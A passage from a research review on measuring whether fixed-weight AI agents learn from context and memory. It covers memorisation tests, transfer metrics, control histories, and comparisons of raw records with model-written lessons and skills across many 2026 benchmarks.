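Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, repeated the comparison with five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 20 datasets. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Variable names raised the median R² by 0.343 with five examples but by only 0.04 with 100. Attaching the right names to the wrong columns removed nearly all the benefit. Six of the datasets appeared after the models were trained, and the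 models did well on those too.

Even when column names are hidden, a model may have memorised the numbers rather than learned from the prompt. Nafar and colleagues suspected this when extra columns improved predictions more than their real importance would explain. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested for memorisation directly by removing every row of one category from the prompt and then asking about rows from that category. A model relying only on the prompt could not give the missing label, but Claude Opus 4.6 recovered it almost perfectly for two famous datasets.

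A model may succeed with anonymous columns without having found a rule. On made-up tasks with two columns, Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Opus 4.6's answers agreed with those of simple distance-based programs up to 92% of the time, as would be expected if it generalised by similarity. Its accuracy fell as they added columns, even when the new columns only recombined the original two, while the accuracy of eight standard programs held steady or rose. In its explanations, the model either described its answers as guesses or gave rules that its predictions didn't follow. However, it had to answer in one pass without tools, and an agent that could run code could fit a standard program to the table.

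These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Ma and colleagues, whose models matched the best standard programs with 100 examples and up to 30 columns. Meaningful names probably explain some of the difference, because without them Ma and colleagues' models also fell behind the best program with 25 or more examples. *Large Language Models as Universal Predictors?* (2025) adds to the disagreement by reporting that GPT-5 and other models predicted numbers poorly.

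### When the examples contradict what the model knows

Ma and colleagues also built 25 tasks from physical formulas in which the two inputs were equal in every example. The models could not tell from the examples alone which input played which role, so they relied on the inputs' names. When the researchers swapped the names, the predicted relation reversed. As the researchers replaced more of the examples with ones that contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards the relation those examples supported. In four of the five models, the shift was consistent with Bayesian updating, in which a learner starts from a prior belief and revises it in proportion to the evidence.

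This looks like sensible learning, but a model that behaved the same way on FakeContext-Bench would fail, because three consistent examples of the false force law would move its answer towards 24. The examples in the formula tasks are measurements of the system in the question, whereas those in FakeContext-Bench are the output of somebody's theory, so a thousand more of them would provide no further evidence about real objects.

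An agent that always follows its context can therefore do well on ICLWorld, and one that always relies on its training can do well on FakeContext-Bench. To detect both kinds of agent, a tester could put two post offices in one context. The context would give the northern office's prices only as the list of four parcels, but state the southern office's tariff as 4 per kilogram with no surcharge. The tester then asks for each office's fee for a 9 kg parcel to Accra, and gives credit only for 29 in the north and 36 in the south.

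## Measuring improvement over a sequence of tasks

An agent in regular use does tasks one at a time and keeps records of earlier ones in its context or in files. Its scores may rise as it does more tasks. To find out why, a tester has to measure its score on the same task with different histories of earlier tasks.

### The accuracy table

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a way to record such measurements. The learner works through T tasks in order, and after each one the tester gives it test questions from all T tasks. R(i,j) is its score on task j after experience with tasks 1 to i. In their work, experience meant training that changed a network's weights. For a model with fixed weights, experience means material added to the context or to stored files.

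Here is an invented example with three tasks:

| Experience so far | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Tasks 1 to 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| None | – | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Backward transfer is the effect of later tasks on earlier ones. It compares the final score on each task with the score just after the learner finished that task:

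BWT = [1/(T − 1)] Σ [R(T,i) − R(i,i)] (over i from 1 to T − 1)

In the example, this is [(0.60 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 0.75)] ÷ 2 = −0.075.

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on one the learner hasn't reached yet. It compares the score just before the learner starts a task with b(i), the score with no experience at all:

FWT = [1/(T − 1)] Σ [R(i − 1,i) − b(i)] (over i from 2 to T)

This is [(0.45 − 0.40) + (0.40 − 0.30)] ÷ 2 = +0.075.

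Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured the baseline b(i) on a network with random weights. A language model has already learned a great deal before its first task, so its baseline has to be the trained model's performance with an empty history.

Negative backward transfer also has a different cause when the weights are fixed. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, a single network learned to recognise handwritten digits at 20 different rotations in sequence. Its backward transfer was −0.08 with one pass through each task's data and −0.40 with five, because new training overwrote the old. A language model with fixed weights can't lose earlier learning this way. If its old records are still in the context, a drop in accuracy on earlier tasks means that it had more trouble finding those records or applied newer ones by mistake.

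### How lookup can produce the same scores

Suppose the three tasks are batches of parcels to price, and the agent keeps every past question with its correct fee. One in twelve task 2 questions repeats a question from task 1. If the agent uses its memory only to look up stored fees, it gets all of these repeats right instead of 40% of them, so its task 2 score rises from 0.40 to 0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 12 = 0.45. If one in seven task 3 questions repeats a question from task 2, its task 3 score rises from 0.30 to 0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.40. These scores match the table, so copying alone gives a forward transfer of +0.075.

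An agent that had worked out part of the tariff, or one that had only learned how to fill in the pricing form, could get the same scores. Backward transfer doesn't distinguish these agents either, because the copier's scores on old tasks would fall if a longer list made entries harder to find, and a rule learner's would fall if it applied the latest rates to old parcels.

### Changing the history

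A tester can learn more by changing the history and keeping the model, the target task and the budget the same.

| History before the target task | What a lower score than with the full history suggests |
|---|---|
| Empty | Something in the history helped |
| Unrelated tasks of equal length | The content helped, beyond general practice with the tools and the form of the answer |
| Related tasks with near-duplicates removed | Part of the gain came from repeated or almost repeated items |
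| The same records in a shuffled order | The agent depended on their order |

The empty history is the minimum. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that rising scores over a sequence can't be credited to memory until a tester has removed the other explanations. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built this control into their scoring. (Their benchmark is separate from CL-bench, despite the similar name.) In one of its tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, and earns more the fewer queries it needs. The researchers run each system with and without its history and divide the difference by the room for improvement:

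normalised gain = (reward with history − reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − reward without)

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, had a normalised gain of 25.4%. This shows that it used its experience, but a copier can also have a gain. In the postal example, the copier's normalised gain on task 2 is 0.05 ÷ 0.60, or one-twelfth, which equals the share of repeated questions. Much of what an agent can learn about the database is also facts to look up, such as which products have prices in cents. Halfway through, the testers rename tables and reformat columns, so an agent that keeps relying on its old facts will make mistakes.

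Chance affects the empty-history score as much as any other. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) therefore averages it over five runs and compares every method with that average.

Comparisons with an unrelated history are less common. *VibeMemBench* (2026) describes one for coding agents, which replaced the records of earlier coding work with four sentences about dumplings, the weather and a cat. With this text, three models solved 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points fewer problems than with no memory, differences small enough to be chance. So extra text alone didn't produce the benefit of real records, although the passage wasn't matched to them in length.

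Relevant records can help an agent much more than other records even if it only looks up answers in them. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) reports a test of individual memories on different kinds of task. A memory helped in 36.0% of cases when it was relevant to the task's answer, but in only 6.8% of matched control cases and 9.4% of random ones. An agent that copied the answer from the memory would produce the same pattern.

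Removing repeated tasks can change the conclusion. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a system that keeps a separate memory for each user-agent pair. Compared with no memory, this raised the pass rate by 12.3 points on tasks the same pair had attempted before. On tasks nobody had attempted, the pass rate was 5.6 points lower, though that could be chance because there were only 52 attempts. In the study's original schedule, 149 of 171 second-round attempts repeated a first-round task, so an overall average would have mostly measured performance on repeats.

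In another schedule from the same study, each round drew 60 tasks at random from 546, so a task almost never returned to the same pair. A version that shared memories between pairs still passed 82.3% of attempts, compared with 70.5% without memory. I estimate that about a third of those tasks would have come up before for some pair.

 Repeats may therefore explain part of this gain too.

Shuffling can remove information carried by the order. In the database task, records from before the renaming are out of date, and an agent that reads the records in random order can't tell which are still correct unless they are dated. Order can also affect results in other ways, so Asawa and colleagues average over five runs that can use different orders. *PATH-Bench* (2026) constructs sequences with chosen relations between the tasks to measure how an agent's path through them affects transfer and forgetting.

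### Many tasks in one prompt

In *Stress-Testing Long-Context Language Models with Lifelong ICL and Task Haystack*, Xu, Ye and Ren (2024) introduced an early design for testing models with fixed weights. They put up to 64 classification tasks one after another in a single prompt, each with an instruction and a few demonstrations. They then repeated one task's instruction and gave the model a new item to classify. The control prompt contained only that task's instruction and demonstrations. A model passed if its accuracy with the long prompt was not significantly lower than with the control prompt. They ran each test with five samples of demonstrations and repeated it with five orders of the tasks.

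This resembles backward transfer, since it measures whether other tasks interfere with one the model has already seen. With 16 tasks and eight demonstrations per category, Mistral-7B's average accuracy fell from 80.3% in the control to 74.2%, and it passed 47.5% of the tests. GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly, from 87.5% to 89.1%, and it passed 88.8%. Rewording the instruction at test time lowered performance, which suggests that the models partly relied on its exact wording to find the right demonstrations.

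Passing these tests is weak evidence of skill. With one demonstration per category, a version of Llama-2-7B passed every test, but its accuracy was only 60.0%. It had scored 47.6% in the control, so the other tasks had helped it, perhaps by showing it the right answer format. An unrelated history can reveal this kind of benefit. All these models are now old, and later benchmarks give agents longer tasks.

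### Five assignments in a row

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on professional work. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, each a "ladder" of five levels set in the same job. In one ladder, a team of chip designers uses an old version of a processor core. The agent lists the bug fixes that version lacks, then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the core's security and writes a notice for customers. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and levels it doesn't reach count as failed. To pass a level, its work must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth.

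The models' weights stayed fixed. Each agent went through all 120 ladders in the same order. Its harness, the software that manages a model's tools and memory, could keep notes and skills from one ladder to the next. The researchers ran the benchmark twice with each of 17 combinations of model and harness. In the first run, an agent could submit its work once per level. In the second, an agent that failed was told which broad category of the checklist it had failed on and could revise and resubmit once.

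The best combination, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. It completed 28 of the 120 ladders in the second run. Across all 17 combinations, the median improvement between the runs was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the most, from 27.0% to 40.2%, and one combination got slightly worse.

The benchmark has no control condition with memory removed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how much retained knowledge contributes would require a further comparison, in which the harness is reset to its initial state before each ladder and everything else stays the same. For the accuracy table, the benchmark provides an agent's score on each level when it first reaches that level, but it has no baseline b(i) and never retests earlier levels, so forward and backward transfer can't be calculated from its scores.

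The 5.3 points don't measure transfer either. They combine the effect of feedback with the effect of a second attempt at the same assignment. A successful revision also unlocks levels the agent would otherwise have missed, so small improvements compound. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each level completes about 8% of its five-level ladders (0.6⁵). If a second attempt raises that chance to 70%, the agent completes about 17%, even if nothing it learned on one level helps it on the next.

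Pass rates can also rise from level to level without any learning because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, an agent reaches the later levels only on the ladders it finds easier. In the second run, the median combination passed 55% of the second levels it reached and 80% of the fifth levels. Suppose an agent never learns, and passes 90% of levels in half of the ladders and 30% in the other half. It passes 60% of first levels. Most of the ladders that remain are easy ones, so it passes 75% of the second levels it reaches and 89% of the fifth.

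The scores show how much connected work a whole system can complete, and they depend on the harness. With the same six models, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of levels in the second run, while OpenClaw passed 16.8%. Memory may explain some of that gap, but the harnesses also differ in other ways.

A better control could use the existing tasks, because the exam can start an agent at any level with the files that earlier levels should have produced. A tester could start two copies of an agent at level 4 with identical files, one with its memory of levels 1 to 3 and one without. The files have to be identical because 88 of the 120 ladders refer to files from earlier levels, and an agent that copies a figure from an old file is only looking it up.

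### Games with hidden rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 new text games whose rules players have to discover. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't, so knowledge of real offices doesn't help. Agents play the five hardest games ten times each and the rest five times each. The learning gain is the average score in the last few rounds minus the average in the first few, with two rounds at each end for games played five times and three for games played ten times.

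For some models, the benchmark includes an empty-history control, in which every round starts with no record of earlier ones. Kimi K3's learning gain was 0.3 points in this control and 16.9 points with full records in its context. Claude Opus 5's gains were −5.1 and 11.4 points. The improvement over rounds therefore came from the records, not from later rounds being easier.

Models with higher scores didn't always gain more. In a comparison of eleven models in the same harness, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, and gained 23.0 points, while Qwen 3.8 Max averaged 51.1 but gained 25.2. A model that starts well has less room to improve, so Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room available.

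A second control bears more directly on lookup. In ten of the games, the characters, objects or layout change each round while the underlying rule stays the same, much like the new instances in ICLWorld. Li and colleagues also ran these games with nothing changing, so that an agent could repeat whatever had worked. The table gives the learning slope, the average number of points gained per round:

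| Model | Same situation each round | New situation each round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the situation repeated, but second slowest when the situation changed. A test with only repeated games would have ranked it first and Qwen last. The game logs are consistent with these results. In one game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Weaker agents sometimes chose the same menu position after the menu had changed.

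The slopes come from only three trials per game, so small differences between them mean little. Some of the improvement in changing games could also come from the agent getting used to the interface. Giving an agent records from a different game would test that.

As in ICLWorld, agents sometimes correctly stated a rule but failed to apply it. In a game about an inn, Opus 5 identified which rooms were unsafe for which guests, but filled the safe rooms too early and had none left for a later guest. In the next round, it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options.

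### Faster work or better work

The accuracy table records how good the final answers are, but experience can also make an agent faster. Qin, Deng and colleagues measured both quality and speed in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026). Five agents built machine learning programs in sequences of three to five related tasks, usually with 30 minutes for each task. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files between tasks, while another started afresh every time. The tasks differed enough that an agent couldn't resubmit an old solution, though it could reuse old code.

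The researchers measured speed by averaging an agent's best score so far over the whole time limit. An agent that goes from 0 to 80 points after 6 of its 30 minutes and stays there gets 80 × 24 ÷ 30 = 64, while one that takes 15 minutes gets 40. On this measure, all five agents did better with their history than fresh copies did without it, by 3.0 to 21.3 points. But their average lead in best score so far fell from 24.0 points a quarter of the way through to 1.2 at the deadline. Only Sonnet 4.6 ended with clearly better solutions, by 7.6 points, and the other agents finished within a point of their fresh copies. The history mostly helped agents produce a first working solution sooner, and in some cases a better one.

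In a smaller experiment on forecasting tasks, every agent started afresh and received notes from related tasks, notes from unrelated tasks or no notes. Compared with unrelated notes, related ones improved the first solution for three of four agents, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but slowed their search afterwards. The fourth agent showed the opposite pattern. Related notes didn't reliably improve the final solutions.

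### Why one control is not enough

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MC-EvoBench*, came closest to using the full set of controls. Their agent played the video game Minecraft, first on one set of tasks and then on a target task in a reset world. It could take its stored experience with it, but no tools or materials. The three kinds of earlier experience had equal budgets of game steps. The figures are the average share of the target task's stages that the agent completed:

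| Earlier experience | Crafting with another wood | Wooden tool | Stone tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| Related tasks | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Unrelated tasks | 20% | 16% | 2.5% |
| Related tasks in shuffled order | 50% | 24% | 7.5% |

On all three targets, the agent did better after related experience than after unrelated experience, but it did at least as well with no experience. If these differences are real, the related history was only less harmful than the unrelated one. A tester who compared only the two histories might have concluded that the agent had learned something useful. With five runs per condition, the differences may not be real.

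The shuffled condition is also hard to interpret. The agent attempted the earlier tasks in a different order and completed none of them, perhaps because many Minecraft tasks need the products of earlier ones. Its history therefore differed in content as well as order. Shuffling the records after the agent had finished would have changed only their order.

The agents' basic ability was also a limit. In separate tests of direct performance, the three best set-ups each made 42 attempts that began with collecting wood, and no more than two of those attempts got as far as a crafting table. An agent that usually fails at the first steps has little chance to use what it has learned about later ones, so a target task should be one the agent can sometimes complete with an empty history.

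## Raw records compared with written lessons

An agent with fixed weights can carry experience between sessions by keeping an episodic store, a collection of unedited records of its past attempts. It can also use consolidation, in which a model rewrites many records into shorter general lessons. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian et al., 2026) describes a stage between these, where the agent corrects or comments on each record separately. Developers often package lessons as a "skill", a document of instructions that the agent reads before it starts work.

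In the post office example, the episodic store is the list of four parcels, and a good lesson would be "3 per kilogram, plus 2 if the city begins with a vowel". An agent with the list has to work out the tariff again for each question, while an agent with only the lesson can price a 9 kg parcel to Accra if the model that wrote the lesson had already found the tariff. Comparing the two therefore directly tests whether a model can form an abstraction and write it down in a usable form.

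### Rewriting the lessons after every task

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave models the same records in three ways:

- One pass: the model reads all the records together and writes its lessons once.
- Grouped: the model does this separately for each type of task, and the agent receives all the resulting lessons.
- Streaming: the model receives a few records at a time and updates its lessons after each batch, as an agent in regular use would.

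In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, streaming scored 17 to 38 percentage points lower than one pass. Grouping the records by task type worked better than mixing them.

Their clearest experiment used ARC-AGI puzzles, which show grids of coloured cells before and after a hidden transformation. The solver has to work out the transformation, in this case by writing a program. Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, and had it write lessons from correct solutions to those same puzzles. With lessons written in one pass, it still solved at least 18 of the 19. With lessons updated after every puzzle, its accuracy had fallen to about 54% by the tenth round. (The paper's abstract says that GPT-5.4 failed on 54% of the puzzles, but the results show a failure rate of about 46%.)

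Each puzzle came with ten worked pairs of grids, so the model still had the evidence it had used to solve the puzzle before, but the lessons led it away from that evidence. When the researchers used a program to search for a better prompt, accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt included an instruction to treat any lesson as a tentative hint.

Ten repetitions of the experiment supported part of the result. Streaming averaged 55.8%, close to the original figure, but one pass averaged only 70.0%. The starting point of 100% was probably too high, because the researchers had chosen puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved, and it may have solved some by luck.

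A larger set of 33 puzzles gives a fairer baseline. It contains every puzzle that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least five of ten runs.

| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after the first round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after the tenth round | 38.5% | 20 |

The loss by the tenth round is 20 points, less than half of what the original experiment suggested but well beyond the variation between runs. In the first round, the lessons helped with some puzzles and made others nearly impossible, so average accuracy hardly changed. The model never solved 11 of the puzzles. Luck can't explain this, because a puzzle with a 50% chance of success has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten failures in a row. The other 22 puzzles must have had an average success rate of about 83%.

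Zhang and colleagues also tested newer models, using a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete its own memory. These are the scores on 50 puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then got worse, but Sonnet 5 still finished above its score without memory. The true decline is somewhat smaller than the table shows, because the highest of several noisy scores is likely to include some good luck. At its best, GPT-5.5 solved only one more puzzle than it did without memory. All four models are weaker than the best models of late 2026.

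Prompt length doesn't seem to be responsible. Padding the prompt with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by less than 4 points.

### How lessons go wrong

One cause is wrong grouping, in which the model combines records that have no rule in common. Zhang and colleagues measured this in ARC-AGI Stream, a test they built from six rules for selecting objects in a grid, such as "the largest object", and seven ways of changing them, such as recolouring or mirroring. Agents that could choose what to keep stored examples of all six selection rules only after 71 steps and 568 examples. When agents had to write lessons from eight new examples at every step, they often merged puzzles with different rules.

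Lessons can also lose the details of when they apply. In ALFWorld, some tasks require putting an object somewhere, while others require cleaning it first. The more often the model rewrote its lessons on one type of task, the more those lessons interfered with the other type. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, an agent that kept one set of lessons through 15 tasks scored 203 points lower than an agent that started a new set for each task. A model that graded the entries found about five times as many overgeneralised lessons in the set kept through all the tasks as in the separate sets.

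Sometimes a lesson lacks a necessary condition from the start. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to read long lists from an application one page at a time. Many of its records had led to the same lesson, which was to continue until a page holds fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the actual default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. The researchers fixed this by rewording the lesson to tell the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page is empty. The system had counted how many records supported each lesson, but that count measured only how often the lesson had come up, not whether it was correct.

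The third cause is overfitting to narrow experience. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles based on a single selection rule, it still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Similarly, a clerk who had seen only parcels to Oslo and Ankara might conclude that every parcel costs 3 per kilogram plus 2. That lesson fits all the records, and more parcels to the same two cities would not correct it.

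### Poor abstraction or lost information

If models write poor lessons, agents might do better with the records themselves. Zhang and colleagues compared the two in a simulated online shop, in ALFWorld, and in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone applications. In seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, putting all the records in the context scored higher than the best lesson-writing method tested. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 91% with all the records, 57% to 75% with three lesson-writing methods, and 52% with no memory.

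One explanation is that the models can't abstract well across cases. Another is that any rewriting loses details the agent will need later, even if the abstraction is good. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on this in ARC-AGI Stream by restricting how GPT-5.4 could update its lessons after each puzzle. The test puzzles were new but used the same selection rules.

| Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
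| None | 38.6% |
| Lessons the model can rewrite | 43.2% |
| Lessons it can only add to, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Lessons it can add or delete but not edit | 64.0% |
| Lessons it can only add to, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Records with solutions described in words | 70.4% |
| Records with solutions in code | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between 70.0% and 76.6% to information lost when the model first writes a lesson. But records whose solutions were in words rather than code scored 70.4%, almost the same as the best lessons, so the remaining difference may only reflect the advantage of having code to reuse. Most of the drop in scores came from steps after the model wrote each lesson.

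This supports the explanation that rewriting loses information, but it doesn't show that the model can abstract well. In the 70.0% condition, the model wrote each lesson from one puzzle without seeing the earlier lessons, so it never had to find what several puzzles had in common. Each new puzzle's ten worked pairs can show a general transformation, but the lesson is still closer to a summary of one case than to a rule drawn from many.

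The test also favours stored cases. Six selection rules and seven changes make 42 combinations. If they are equally common, a stream of 400 puzzles contains nine or ten of each, so an agent with all the records can usually find an old program that needs little alteration. The success of raw records here is good evidence that they help with familiar kinds of task, but weaker evidence that the models' lessons contain no usable abstraction.

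Jayaram and colleagues found that detail matters even when the agent has no raw records to consult. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write 290 short lessons from its attempts at AppWorld training tasks, then condense them in two ways. Its success rate on new tasks rose from 79.8% to 82.7% with 12 general rules, and to 89.3% with 191 guidelines that merged only lessons with the same meaning. Of the 191 guidelines, 144 each came from a single lesson, which a summary would tend to leave out because it had come up only once.

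More detail wasn't better for every model. The success rate of gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model, rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, but to 55.4% with about 29 selected ones. That difference is only seven tasks, and Jayaram and colleagues treat anything under about five as noise. Even between identical runs of DeepSeek, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome.

An agent can keep both raw records and written lessons. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes ExpeL, a system that retrieves past cases along with the lessons drawn from them. Keeping the cases lets an agent check a lesson's assumptions when a new task differs from the old ones. A clerk who still had the records of the four parcels could see that the rule "3 per kilogram plus 2" fails for Riga.

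### Lessons that help on new tasks

The balance may shift towards lessons when new tasks are less like the old ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, tested coding agents on six benchmarks, each time using only memories from the other benchmarks. The memories came in four forms, from the agent's full sequence of commands to an "insight", a short piece of general advice. These are the results for GPT-5-mini, with a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded:

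| Memory from other benchmarks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 52.3% |
| Full sequence of commands | 53.4% |
| Selected steps | 53.8% |
| Summary of the attempt | 54.6% |
| Insight | 56.0% |

The order is the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues found for stored cases, although insights and full sequences differ by only about 13 tasks out of 490. Two differences between the studies may explain the reversal. Kim and colleagues' model wrote each insight from a single attempt, and the insight was not revised later. The target tasks also came from different benchmarks, where old commands could be harmful. In one case, an agent followed a stored sequence from another machine learning task and ran into an error.

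Most of what transferred was working habits, such as writing a quick test before submitting a change. Reusing an algorithm or programming strategy accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. The insights helped agents on unfamiliar tasks, but the study gives little evidence that the models had learned a new rule about the subject matter.

Specific advice is sometimes more useful than general advice. In *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had five models write skills from the experience of six agents in five domains, and tested each skill on new tasks in the same domain. The skills helped in 75% of the 150 combinations and did harm in 25%. The better ones tended to name a specific way of failing and a remedy, such as calculating a spreadsheet value in advance when the program won't evaluate formulas. Advice for a familiar domain can include such details, but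 advice for a different domain has to leave them out.

Reading a lesson is a poor way to tell whether it will work. When GPT-5.4 compared pairs of skills by their text alone, it picked the more useful one 46.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the skills' actual performance differed by at least 5 points, it was right only 15.8% of the time, so it probably preferred some quality that made skills worse. A tester should therefore measure how well an agent performs with a lesson.

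*From Context to Skills* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Ctx2Skill, a system that writes skills for CL-bench, the benchmark of unfamiliar documents. One copy of a model invents questions about a document, another answers them using its current skills, and GPT-5.1 grades the answers. Further copies study the failures and revise the skills. After five rounds of five questions, the system retests every version of the skills on some of the hardest and easiest questions and keeps the version with the best balance between the two.

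These skills raised GPT-4.1's score on the real benchmark from 11.1% to 16.5%, and GPT-5.1's from 21.1% to 25.8%. Skills that GPT-4.1 wrote in a single reading, without the questions and revisions, raised its score only to 12.3%. So revising lessons can help when the system tests them, but later rounds still made them worse. GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% with skills from the first round alone and 14.7% with those from the fifth.

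The original document stayed in the prompt throughout, so the skills may have helped mainly by pointing out rules the model would otherwise have overlooked. Zhong and colleagues got a similar improvement on CL-bench by having the model list a task's specifications. GPT-5.1 was also the official grader for the benchmark, so the skills may have adapted partly to its preferences. Removing the document before the test would show how much usable information the skills contained.

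### Giving one model's lessons to another

A lesson may help its author only because the wording reminds it of something it already knows. Giving the lesson to another model tests whether the text itself is useful. Si and colleagues exchanged skills between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1:

| Model taking the test | No skills | Skills by GPT-4.1 | Skills by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 16.5% | 16.1% |
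| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 23.1% | 25.8% |

Both models gained from the other's skills, but each did best with its own. Kim and colleagues also found that models gained from other models' insights, though usually less than from their own. Part of a lesson's value therefore seems to depend on how well the model that wrote it matches the model that uses it.

The strongest models don't always write the best lessons. In Huang and colleagues' spreadsheet tests, GPT-5.4 scored highest when no model had written lessons, called skills, to read, but it wrote the least helpful skills of the five models that wrote them. The small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the most helpful ones. A skill's benefit also depends on which model reads it, as the same skill raised one model's score by 1.8 points and another's by 9.5.

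*SkillGen* (2026) reports 120 transfers between models, of which 70% did no harm and 42% raised scores by more than 5 points. The 70% is inflated because the system replaced some rejected skills with ones that did nothing, which count as harmless. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), one agent's skills raised the score of another agent, Hermes, by 14.66 points, more than human-written skills did. The first agent's skills appear to have been tied to individual tasks that Hermes then attempted, so they could have included part of the answer. Transfer between models doesn't show transfer between tasks unless the tasks also change.

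### Removing the records

The most demanding test replaces the records with the written lesson, as in the second grade of durability, and also gives the agent a new family of tasks.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, came close to this. Their agents attempted 200 spreadsheet problems. Copies of the model proposed changes to a skill document, each based on one attempt, and then combined all the proposals by merging them in groups. The final agent received the document and no records. Besides new spreadsheet problems, the researchers tested it on two sets of questions about tables, WikiTableQuestions and HiTab. These are scores for a Qwen model with 122 billion weights, including its largest gain, which came from a skill written by a smaller Qwen model:

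| Skill document | WikiTableQuestions | HiTab |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5% | 14.4% |
| Draft written without any records | 23.7% | 17.4% |
| Draft revised from failed attempts | 81.4% | 45.6% |
| Written by people | 74.7% | 41.3% |

The draft written without records is a control that shows what a model could have advised from its training alone. That advice was almost useless, so the gain must have come from the experience. Six skills developed from such drafts raised this model's score on WikiTableQuestions by anywhere from 8 to 58 points. Across all the table questions, 5 of 48 comparisons showed a loss.

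The skills that transferred may have been fairly basic. The researchers had converted the tables into spreadsheet files, and a model of this size that answers only 21.5% of such questions probably struggles with the files or the answer format. The most common lessons in a related run were about recalculating formulas, checking the target cells and deleting rows safely. In mathematics, where the models already scored 83% to 90% on competition problems, skills learned from other problems changed their scores by −1.2 to +5.5 points.

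Two smaller results also concern lessons on new tasks. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (2026) found that skills transferred better to unseen tasks when the agent first worked out a general model of the task than when it wrote the skills directly from demonstrations. However, the unseen tasks belonged to the same families as the demonstrated ones. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), skills from one robot task saved time on another but improved first-time success for only some agents.

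A full version of the test would compare five conditions on the same new tasks:

| What the fresh session receives | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Existing ability |
| A lesson written without records | Advice the writer knew from training |
| A lesson from unrelated records | General habits and the form of the answer |
| The relevant records | What the agent can work out from cases during the test |
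| A lesson from the relevant records | What the writer had already abstracted |

Trace2Skill does not test the effect of supplying the relevant records or an unrelated lesson. It does compare its skills with a system that retrieves stored lessons, and the skills generally did better on spreadsheets, mathematics and questions about document images. It did not test retrieval on the table questions because they were too unlike the stored problems.

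ARC-AGI Stream would suit the full version because its selection rules and changes can be combined freely. The records could include puzzles that recolour the largest object and puzzles that mirror objects of a certain colour, but none that mirror the largest object. An agent tested on mirroring the largest object would then have no complete program to copy. If it succeeded with only the lessons from these records, but failed with lessons from unrelated records, the lesson writer must have separated the selection rule from the change and described both well enough to reuse.

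## What theory says about learning with fixed weights

An agent can write a useful lesson only if its model has inferred a rule from the records. Theorists have tried to explain when a model with fixed weights can do this and how much its training limits the rules it can infer.

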